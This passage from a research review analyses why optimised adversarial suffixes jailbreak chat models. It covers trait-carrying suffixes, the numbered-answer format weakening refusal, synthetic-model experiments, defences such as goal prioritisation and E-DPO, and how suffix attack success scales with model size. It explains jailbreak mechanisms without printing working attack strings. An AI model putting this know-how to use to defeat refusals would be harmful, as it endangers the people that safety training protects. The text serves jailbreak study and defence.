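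So GCG can succeed where there is no conflict. This is weaker evidence about how it succeeds in a chat model, partly because BERT models process text in both directions. The suffix can therefore change how the classifier represents the harmful words before it, which it can't do in a chat model. An attack on a classifier also needs only one wrong label, whereas an attack on a chat model has to make it write a relevant harmful answer.

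Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Targeting Alignment* that chat models contain something like a classifier, which would make the comparison closer. They built candidate classifiers from parts of chat models and compared their outputs with whether the full models refused or complied. Using as little as 20% of the model, the best candidates scored above 80% on F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. If one part of a chat model determines whether it refuses or complies, a suffix may exploit shortcuts in that part much as it does in a separate classifier.

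Even that would not settle the competing-objectives hypothesis, because a suffix can change a classifier's label either by raising the score for "safe" or by lowering the score for "unsafe". In a chat model, it can likewise raise the score for "Sure" or lower the score for the first word of a refusal.

Suffixes also work on a language model that returns decisions instead of text. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked Jev, a commercial model that takes a developer's question and a document in separate fields and returns a probability for each possible answer. Their suffixes, found by a search over words rather than by GCG, reversed 122 of 264 correct decisions. They reversed 155 when the question also included a warning that the document was untrusted and that instructions inside it were not commands. This result counts against the suffixes acting as instructions. Plain commands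 to give the wrong answer reversed no decisions.

The totals combine opposite effects, though. On four of the nine datasets, the warning cut the number of reversals from 42 to 7, as it should if those suffixes worked partly as instructions. On the other five, it raised the number from 80 to 148. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to words the warning shared with the suffixes, which completed a pattern the model responded to. Shuffling the words of a suffix eliminated its effect.

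### Suffixes built from harmless traits

Researchers can also change the conflict in a chat model by building a suffix from harmless material only. Zhao, Li and colleagues did this in *Unleashing the Unseen* (2026) to test whether adversarial suffixes are features, meaning patterns the model normally uses, rather than accidental flaws. They took the idea from earlier research on image recognition. An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too!* (2024), gives a more direct reason for the experiment, which is that GCG suffixes occasionally made models answer point by point.

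The team collected 1,000 harmless prompts and had Llama-2-7B-Chat produce one set of answers in verse and another in numbered points. GPT-4 filtered out anything harmful. The researchers then optimised one suffix per format to make a model give answers like these to any prompt. Some suffixes consisted of real tokens. Others were free vectors fed directly into the network, which didn't have to match any token. Using free vectors gives the search far more room but requires access to the model's internals.

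Each suffix was tested on 500 other harmless prompts, to see whether the format carried over, and on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses in both tests.

| | Verse suffix: harmless answers in verse | Verse suffix: attack success | Points suffix: harmless answers in points | Points suffix: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, tokens | 88.4% | 0.0% | 87.0% | 67.8% |
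| Llama-2-7B-Chat, free vectors | 96.4% | 3.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, free vectors | 85.4% | 5.4% | 94.4% | 93.6% |
| Vicuna-7B, free vectors | 95.6% | 91.8% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Mistral-7B, tokens | 77.0% | 66.8% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| Mistral-7B, free vectors | 94.4% | 89.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

The most striking result is for Llama 2, where a suffix made without any harmful request or answer reached 67.8%, nearly as high as the 76.7% that the best of 1,000 GCG suffixes reached on the same requests. The results for Vicuna and Mistral are harder to interpret because both models have weak safety training and the comparison doesn't include a success rate without a suffix.

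Fine-tuning produced a similar pattern without a suffix. Llama 2 complied with 80.4% of harmful requests after Zhao, Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on the answers in numbered points, compared with 14.2% after the verse answers and 20.2% after ordinary harmless ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 72.7%, 4.9% and 0.5%. The numbered format itself therefore seems to weaken refusal, whether it comes from a suffix or from training.

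The team also ran the experiment in reverse. They optimised suffixes on harmful requests and answers, appended them to harmless prompts, and looked for traits the responses shared. One suffix made the model write tips for staying healthy as a BASIC program. Another made its answers repetitive. Each of these two suffixes imposed its trait on between 54% and 63% of harmless prompts and succeeded on about 90% of harmful requests. A suffix made of real tokens produced bullet points on 78.6% of harmless prompts and succeeded on 77.8% of harmful requests.

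These examples show that an optimised suffix can carry a recognisable trait, but not that the trait causes the jailbreak. One suffix made Llama 2 tell stories in response to only 28.6% of harmless prompts, yet it succeeded on 93.5% of harmful requests, so the storytelling looks more like a side effect than the cause. Zhao, Li and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their suffixes produced no trait they could identify, but don't report how many.

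### Instruction following or a dominant feature

A suffix that makes a model answer in numbered points has much the same effect as a request for numbered points. The suffix might therefore be an instruction in unreadable form, and it would succeed on harmful requests because the model puts instruction following ahead of safety. Zhao, Li and colleagues instead describe the suffix as carrying a feature so strong that it dominates the model's behaviour and suppresses the refusal.

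Strength alone can't explain their results. On Llama 2, the verse vectors imposed their style on harmless prompts almost as reliably as the numbered vectors did, but hardly ever undid a refusal. Verse may be more compatible with refusing. A model can write a refusal in verse, but the numbered answers in the published examples open directly with the first point, which leaves no room for "I cannot". Once an answer to a harmful request has opened that way, the tendency to continue text could produce the rest of the answer, as it did after Deng and colleagues' cue ending in "First".

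If this is right, prefilling the number "1" without any suffix should work nearly as well as the suffix. Another useful control would be a plain request for numbered points. If it imposed the format on harmless prompts as reliably as the suffix does but left refusals intact, the suffix would have to do more than an instruction does. Zhao, Li and colleagues suspect that the format's link with the content of harmful answers also plays a part, because many harmful requests ask for step-by-step instructions. The numbered format would then make harmful help in particular more likely, as well as making refusal words less likely.

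As evidence for dominance, the team measured the final vector from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. They computed it for the request alone, the suffix alone, and the two together. They then correlated the vector for the two together with each of the others. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no relation.

| Suffix | Correlation with request alone | Correlation with suffix alone |
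|---|---|---|
| Twenty exclamation marks | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Verse, free vectors | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| GCG, separate suffix for each request | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Numbered points, free vectors | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Repetition, free vectors | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| BASIC program, free vectors | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The correlations follow partly from whether the suffix succeeds. When it fails, the model is about to write "I cannot" with or without the suffix, so the two vectors are bound to be similar. When it succeeds, the first word changes and the similarity has to fall. The correlations could therefore be the same whether the suffix overpowered a refusal or prevented it from forming.

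With the BASIC suffix, the model's state just before the answer had little in common with its state when given the request alone, yet the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. The content of the request must therefore have reached the answer in some other form or by some other route, as the hijacking experiments also suggest.

### Separate attacks on small synthetic models

A single jailbreak of a real chat model can exploit both of the failure modes that Wei and colleagues describe, which makes the two hard to separate. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), Jain, Lubana and colleagues created separate attacks for each failure mode. They trained transformers on an artificial language, using models with about three million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of Llama-2-7B.

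Each prompt in this language named two operations and then gave a string of symbols that followed a grammar. Each operation replaced every symbol with another by a fixed rule, and the model had to write the result. Whether a prompt was unsafe depended on the combination of operation and symbols, much as "design" is harmful with "bomb" but not with "cycle". Safety training taught the models to answer unsafe combinations with a null symbol, the equivalent of a refusal. The study compared three training methods: supervised examples, direct preference optimization (DPO), and unlearning, which also penalises the unwanted answer.

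They tested two versions of competing objectives. One prompt named both a safe and an unsafe operation, and the other mixed symbols for which an operation was safe with symbols for which the same operation was unsafe. For mismatched generalisation, they used an operation that never appeared in safety training but did exactly the same thing as one that did. The optimised attack added between one and ten free vectors after the symbols and adjusted them until the model carried out the unsafe operation. These vectors were equivalent to an adversarial suffix, although they didn't have to match real tokens.

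The table gives each model's accuracy at carrying out the operations when the researchers used the larger of their two learning rates.

| Safety training | Unsafe prompt, no attack | Competing operations | Competing symbols | Unfamiliar operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | 51.6% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 11.8% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 5.0% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

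These figures are useful for ranking the attacks, but they are probably not ordinary success rates. On unsafe prompts without an attack, the same supervised model scored 99.8% for writing the null symbol and 51.6% for carrying out the operations, and a single set of answers could not produce both scores. The researchers may have scored each symbol after supplying the correct ones before it. The scores would then include some of the effect of prefilling.

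To see how the attacks got past safety training, Jain and colleagues looked at what that training had changed. Let $W_{\text{before}}$ and $W_{\text{after}}$ be the weights of an MLP layer before and after safety training, and let $\Delta W$ be the difference. For an input $a$ to that layer,

$$W_{\text{after}}\,a = W_{\text{before}}\,a + \Delta W a$$

$\Delta W a$ was much larger for unsafe prompts than for safe ones, where it was close to zero and so barely changed the layer's output. The activations of safe and unsafe prompts therefore formed separate clusters, especially in the later layers.

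Successful attacks of all three kinds produced activations much like those of safe prompts, and $\Delta W$ had little effect on them. Stronger attacks moved the activations closer to the safe cluster. Competing symbols and the unfamiliar operation moved them further than competing operations did, and the optimised attack moved them further with each vector the researchers added.

The optimised attacks therefore resemble both of the other types, and the similarity depends on an attack's strength rather than its kind. Jain and colleagues don't match the optimised attacks to either failure mode. In their conference slides, they conclude that the safety update does not generalise to jailbreaks, which is close to the language of mismatched generalisation, but they apply this conclusion to the competing-objective attacks too.

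This result fits poorly with the idea that instruction following and safety compete. If instruction following had overpowered safety, $\Delta W$ should have acted on the attack prompts at roughly its usual strength and been outweighed, but it barely acted on them. In these models, even the attacks designed to set two objectives against each other seem to have worked by not triggering the safety response.

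An experiment with the weights supports this for two of the three training methods. Jain and colleagues multiplied the safety update $\Delta W$ by up to 1.5, which should help only if an attack still triggers the update to some extent. In models with supervised safety training, this made the jailbreaks less successful and did little harm on safe prompts. In models trained with DPO or unlearning, there was no such improvement, as one would expect if the attacks had avoided the update almost entirely.

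These measurements have the same weakness as measurements of the refusal direction, because the two clusters also differ in what the model is about to write. Jain and colleagues analysed only successful attacks, so some movement towards the safe cluster would appear regardless of how the attack worked, particularly in the last layers of a six-layer network. The small effect of $\Delta W$ is better evidence, because it concerns what safety training contributes, but Jain and colleagues measured it mainly in the late layers too.

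The artificial attacks also leave out the language-modelling part of the hypothesis. Their competing operations set one task against another, which resembles a conflict between instruction following and safety, but the prompts have no equivalent of an agreeable opening that the model then continues. The models had learned to predict the next symbol, but no experiment varied how strongly next-symbol prediction favoured an unsafe answer. A mixed string of symbols may also be close to the safe cluster simply because half of it is safe.

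Jain and colleagues repeated some of their analysis on Llama 2 and Llama 3, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe instructions. Safe and unsafe prompts again formed separate clusters after training. But Meta had not released a version of Llama 2 with instruction training and no safety training, so the difference in weights combined the effects of both. They compared attack types only in the small models. The closest parallel in a chat model is the drop in the refusal signal that Arditi and colleagues measured with a single suffix. This parallel makes it more plausible that suffixes in chat models also keep the safety response from starting, but it doesn't show what happens once the answer has begun.

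## Evidence from changed training and from larger models

An explanation of suffixes should also predict which changes in training make a model resist them. Some remedies have already provided such tests. Qi and colleagues' recovery training cut GCG's success by about half or more, and interventions on attention heads and on hijacking weakened jailbreaks without retraining. Changing the training goal tests the competing-objectives hypothesis more directly, because under that hypothesis the conflict comes from training.

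A remedy that works supports one explanation over its rivals only if the rivals predicted a different result. Suffixes fitted to the original model may fail on a retrained model simply because they no longer fit, so the best test is to search for new suffixes on the retrained model.

### Ranking safety above helpfulness

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, blame jailbreaks on a conflict between helpfulness and safety. They think ordinary training teaches a model to refuse plain harmful requests but never teaches it which goal comes first. If they are right, teaching the model this ranking explicitly should help against attacks it has not seen.

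The training data included each harmful request twice, once with an instruction to put safety first and a refusal, and once with an instruction to put helpfulness first and a harmful answer. The model also learned to write a short analysis of whether answering would break the instruction, and then to give its final response. After training, the developer adds the safety-first instruction to every request.

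The test set had 50 jailbreaks, four of them ready-made strings from gradient searches. The team combined each jailbreak with 20 harmful questions, so 80 prompts used the optimised strings. The training data contained no such strings.

| Success rate of the optimised strings | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on helpful answers only | 73.8% | 65.0% |
| Refusals of jailbreaks added | 43.8% | 43.8% |
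| Goal prioritisation | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| Goal prioritisation without the written analysis | 36.3% | 32.5% |
| Goal prioritisation without the harmful answers | 12.5% | 10.0% |

Goal prioritisation clearly worked, but the last two rows cast doubt on the reason. The harmful answers are meant to teach the model that the two instructions differ, yet leaving them out made the results worse by less than four percentage points. Leaving out the written analysis made them worse by more than 26. The analysis may help the model to apply the ranking, but it also changes how the output begins. A suffix optimised to produce "Sure, here is" straight after the template tokens would have to work even though an analysis of the request came first. Every explanation of suffixes predicts that this would help the defence.

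A prompt-only version raises the same doubt. On ChatGPT, it lowered the success rate of the optimised strings from 41.2% to 5.0%. A plain reminder to be safe, with no ranking, lowered it to 6.2%, a difference of one prompt in 80. Zhang and colleagues had argued that such a reminder leaves the conflict unresolved because it doesn't tell the model how to weigh safety against helpfulness. The ranking was clearly better on Vicuna-13B, where the strings succeeded 5.0% of the time, compared with 18.8% with the reminder.

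In this account, safety conflicts with helpfulness, and the method does nothing to reduce the model's tendency to continue text. It even uses the ordinary language-modelling loss to teach the ranking. The results are therefore good evidence that training can make refusal more robust, but they provide little evidence about whether a meaningless string works by strengthening that tendency. Zhang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own defence with four handwritten prompts, but they did not run a new gradient search against it.

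### Changing the reference in the penalty

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich criticize the training formula itself. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to reproduce the harmful text in its data, and that supervised fine-tuning can make harmful answers rare but doesn't eliminate them. They write of the KL penalty that "this regularization is exactly the problem", because it discourages the final model from moving away from a reference model that still gives those answers some probability.

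They keep the penalty but change the prompt that the reference model receives. For a harmful prompt $x$, the reference model instead receives $x_s$, the same prompt with a prefix that asks for an ethical response. The objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_s)\big)$$

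The same algebra as for the original objective gives the log-odds of complying in the best possible model:

$$\log\frac{\pi^{*}(c\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(f\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c\mid x_s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(f\mid x_s)} + \frac{r(x,c)-r(x,f)}{\beta}$$

The method changes only the base term, which makes it the closest existing test of the idea that safety training fails because it keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. In the earlier worked example, a prefix that made the reference odds even instead of 4 to 1 would lower compliance from about 3% to 0.7% with the same rewards.

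Su and colleagues applied the change to DPO and called the result E-DPO. They compared it with ordinary DPO and with the reference model on HarmBench and on 100 AdvBench requests.

| Attack success rate | Reference model | DPO | E-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, request alone | 32.25% | 27.50% | 23.50% |
| HarmBench, GCG | 59.25% | 53.00% | 47.50% |
| AdvBench, request alone | 6% | 0% | 0% |
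| AdvBench, GCG | 80% | 47% | 38% |

E-DPO lowered the average success rate across 11 kinds of prompt, including the plain request, from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench and from 28.4% to 20.9% on AdvBench. On a general test of helpfulness, DPO scored 6.8 and E-DPO scored 6.6, so the gain in safety came with only a small loss of helpfulness.

E-DPO lowered attack success, as the hypothesis predicts, but the improvement isn't specific to suffixes. On HarmBench, it lowered the log-odds of success by 0.21 for plain requests and by 0.22 for GCG. This would happen if the prefix shifts the base term by a fixed amount and leaves the suffix's own effect unchanged. It would also happen if the suffix weakened refusal, so this result isn't enough to tell which term suffixes act on. On AdvBench, the difference between 47 and 38 successes in 100 could be due to chance.

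Varying $\beta$ would separate the two terms better, but Su and colleagues used default training settings and changed only the reference.

The table shows that ordinary DPO, with the supposedly harmful penalty in place, cut GCG's success on AdvBench from 80% to 47%, a larger effect than the one the experiment tested.

### Preference training and plain fine-tuning

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) reported a similar difference across many more models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. They ran GCG on two groups of open models. The first, which includes Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, was trained with reinforcement learning or DPO. The second had learned to refuse only by imitating examples, through supervised fine-tuning. In each run, they searched for one string that would work on 25 harmful requests at once.

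Early in the search, the strings raised the rate of harmful answers by 40 percentage points or more in the fine-tuned models, but did not raise it in Llama-2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B. Longer searches often failed too. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, three strings raised the rate by an average of only 4 points.

Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. On plain harmful requests from five benchmarks, the resulting model gave fewer harmful answers on average than Starling-7B did. But it lacked Llama-2-7B-Chat's resistance to suffixes, and GCG quickly jailbroke it.

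This is some evidence against the claim that the penalty causes the conflict. Reinforcement learning and DPO normally include an explicit penalty for diverging from the reference model, while supervised fine-tuning has none. If the penalty were the main cause, the models trained with supervised fine-tuning should have been harder to attack.

A possible reason for the opposite result is that preference training keeps widening the gap between refusing and complying after the model already refuses. Take a model that starts out equally likely to do either. Fine-tuning on a refusal pulls with a force proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of refusing. By the time $p$ reaches 0.999, the pull is 0.2% of what it was. In DPO the pull is proportional to

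$$\sigma(-m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

where $m$ is $\beta$ times the growth in the log-odds of refusing. At $p = 0.999$ the log-odds have grown by 6.9. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $m$ is 0.69, and the pull is still two thirds of its original strength. A suffix would then have a larger gap to overcome, whichever term it acts on.

However, the only controlled comparison in the study shows no such advantage. Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model twice on the same data, once with fine-tuning and once with DPO, and both versions were about equally easy to attack. They suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work well. Several of the robust models had also been through extensive human testing for weaknesses, so their robustness may come from more thorough safety training rather than from the algorithm.

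Meade and colleagues limited each search to 24 hours and claim only that most searches fail, so good suffixes for these models may still exist. Zou and colleagues had found one that worked on 84% of new requests for Llama 2. Meade and colleagues' results are compatible with a conflict between language modelling and safety that never disappears entirely, but its strength evidently depends heavily on training.

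### The same response with and without the attack

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, collected cases where a model refused a harmful request but answered it once they had added jailbreak text. They then trained the model on these cases to respond to the jailbreak as it had to the plain request. The added text included role-play, long lists of harmless requests, and adversarial prefixes and suffixes.

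If the cause is mismatched generalisation, training on extra data should work, because it extends refusal to inputs that earlier training had not reached. The competing-objectives hypothesis gives less reason to expect this, since Wei and colleagues traced that failure to the training objective rather than the dataset. With about a thousand training examples, the jailbreaks' success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9% on one set of harmful requests. Extra data can evidently help a lot, at least against jailbreaks like these.

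Some of the improvement came from refusing more in general. The trained model answered 75.5% of harmless requests that look harmful, whereas a second version of the method kept the rate at 88.3%. The success rates also come from a mixture of jailbreaks, so they don't show how well the training works against optimised suffixes, let alone against suffixes found by a new search on the trained model.

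The second version is interesting because it targets the model's internal state. It trains the activations $h$ under the jailbreak to match those the original model has for the plain request:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\Big[\big\lVert h_{t,\ell}(x_{\text{jailbreak}}) - h^{\text{original}}_{t,\ell}(x_{\text{plain}}) \big\rVert^2\Big]$$

The average covers every layer $\ell$, but only the final tokens $t$ that both prompts share. When the attack text is a suffix, the shared ending is only the chat template tokens. So for suffixes, this method is meant to restore exactly the state that hijacking disturbs.

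The method was much less effective overall than training on responses. Averaged over two benchmarks, jailbreaks still succeeded 38.1% of the time, compared with 5.7%. These figures would count against the hijacking account if they covered only suffixes, but they include other jailbreaks, most of which change more of the prompt than its ending. Irpan and colleagues expected the method to be weaker against text at the end, where it has so few tokens to work on, though they report that it still helped. Separate results for suffixes would help test whether restoring the template tokens is enough.

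### Suffixes on larger models

Wei and colleagues predicted that scaling would not remove either of their failure modes. The clearest test compares models of different sizes from one family. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran GCG on the chat versions of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They counted only requests that each model had refused before the attack, so requests that a small model would have answered anyway could not inflate the attack's success rate. That rate fell steadily as the models got larger.

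Without safety training, size protected models much less reliably. Howe and colleagues also attacked classifiers built from base models of many sizes. In judging film reviews, GCG succeeded on almost all examples with the smallest model and on under 20% with the largest. In spotting spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one more than 50 times smaller. When they trained the classifiers on adversarial examples, the larger ones needed fewer examples to become robust. Larger models therefore seem to resist suffixes partly because they learn more from the same safety training.

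Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, found an even steeper decline in Google's Gemma 3 family, using a faster relative of GCG. The success rate was 57.7% for the model with 1 billion parameters, 33.6% for 4 billion and zero for 12 billion. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, a very generous measure. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it counted 39% of plain harmful requests as successes, while two safety classifiers found none of the answers harmful. The rates for the smaller Gemma models are therefore probably much too high, but the zero is more convincing because even this generous measure found no successes.

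These results go against the expectation that mismatched generalisation gets worse with scale, at least for suffixes. That expectation makes most sense for attacks that require the model to have a particular skill, such as reading Base64. A garbled suffix requires no such skill, so a more capable model has no obvious disadvantage.

The prediction from competing objectives was only that scaling would not remove the conflict, so a lower success rate doesn't refute it. All these searches also had limited computing power. Howe and colleagues found that the success rate rises smoothly as the attacker uses more computing power, even against classifiers with adversarial training. In their tests, a defender who doubled the computing power used for that training could expect the attacker to match it by less than doubling their own. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, but the attacker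 still had the advantage at the sizes tested.

A suffix can also work on a much larger model from the same family. Hofer and colleagues optimised strings on Qwen3-4B for hidden-instruction attacks on AI agents, then tried them on Qwen3-235B, which is almost 60 times larger. The strings succeeded 24.4% of the time when optimised on a single task and 29.6% when optimised on several. These attacks hijack an agent's task and need not involve a harmful request, so they tell us more about the robustness of larger models than about refusal.

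### Reasoning models and current systems

Reasoning models make the search harder because they can reconsider the request before they reach the agreeable opening that GCG aims for, which has little to do with their size. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran the search directly on gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open reasoning model. With GPT-4o as judge, the search succeeded on 4.0% of AdvBench requests, compared with 62.6% on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 39.9% on a Llama model with 1 billion.

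Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to size, but the three models come from different developers and only the largest one reasons before it answers. On harmful coding requests, that model's rate rose to 12.3%. Tan and colleagues suggest that its reasoning depends on judging whether a response is harmful, which is harder for code. If so, the suffix works better where the model has a weaker basis for refusing.

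Reasoning itself may add only modest protection. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, the transferred strings worked on the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length 21.7% and 22.3% of the time, not far below the rates for the ordinary version.

A low attack success rate under standard GCG may also be due to a weak search. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new search algorithms that achieved success rates of up to 80% against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI safety model, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms.

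The broadest evidence on the newest open models comes from *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, on 264 harmful prompts with and without known jailbreaks. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them. It rose by about 21 percentage points on average among the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers with jailbreaks than without them.

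The larger models may be more robust, but Maple and colleagues note that a model might instead fail to understand the altered prompt, or refuse because it recognises the style of a jailbreak. The automatic judge adds further doubt, because it wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers on a calibration set. That error rate would have produced an overall unsafe rate higher than the reported 18.65%, so the judge must have behaved differently on the benchmark. The attacks were also fixed in advance and used no access to the models' weights, so the results provide little evidence about a suffix optimised against one of these models.

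Results from commercial systems are even harder to interpret. Hofer and colleagues' strings, which had not transferred to GPT-5, also succeeded less than 2% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but nobody had fitted them to either model. A company may also screen inputs and outputs with separate filters, or block known attacks, without saying so. Meade and colleagues largely set aside their results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this reason. A filter that catches a garbled string before the model reads it protects users, but it doesn't change any conflict between language modelling and refusal inside the model.
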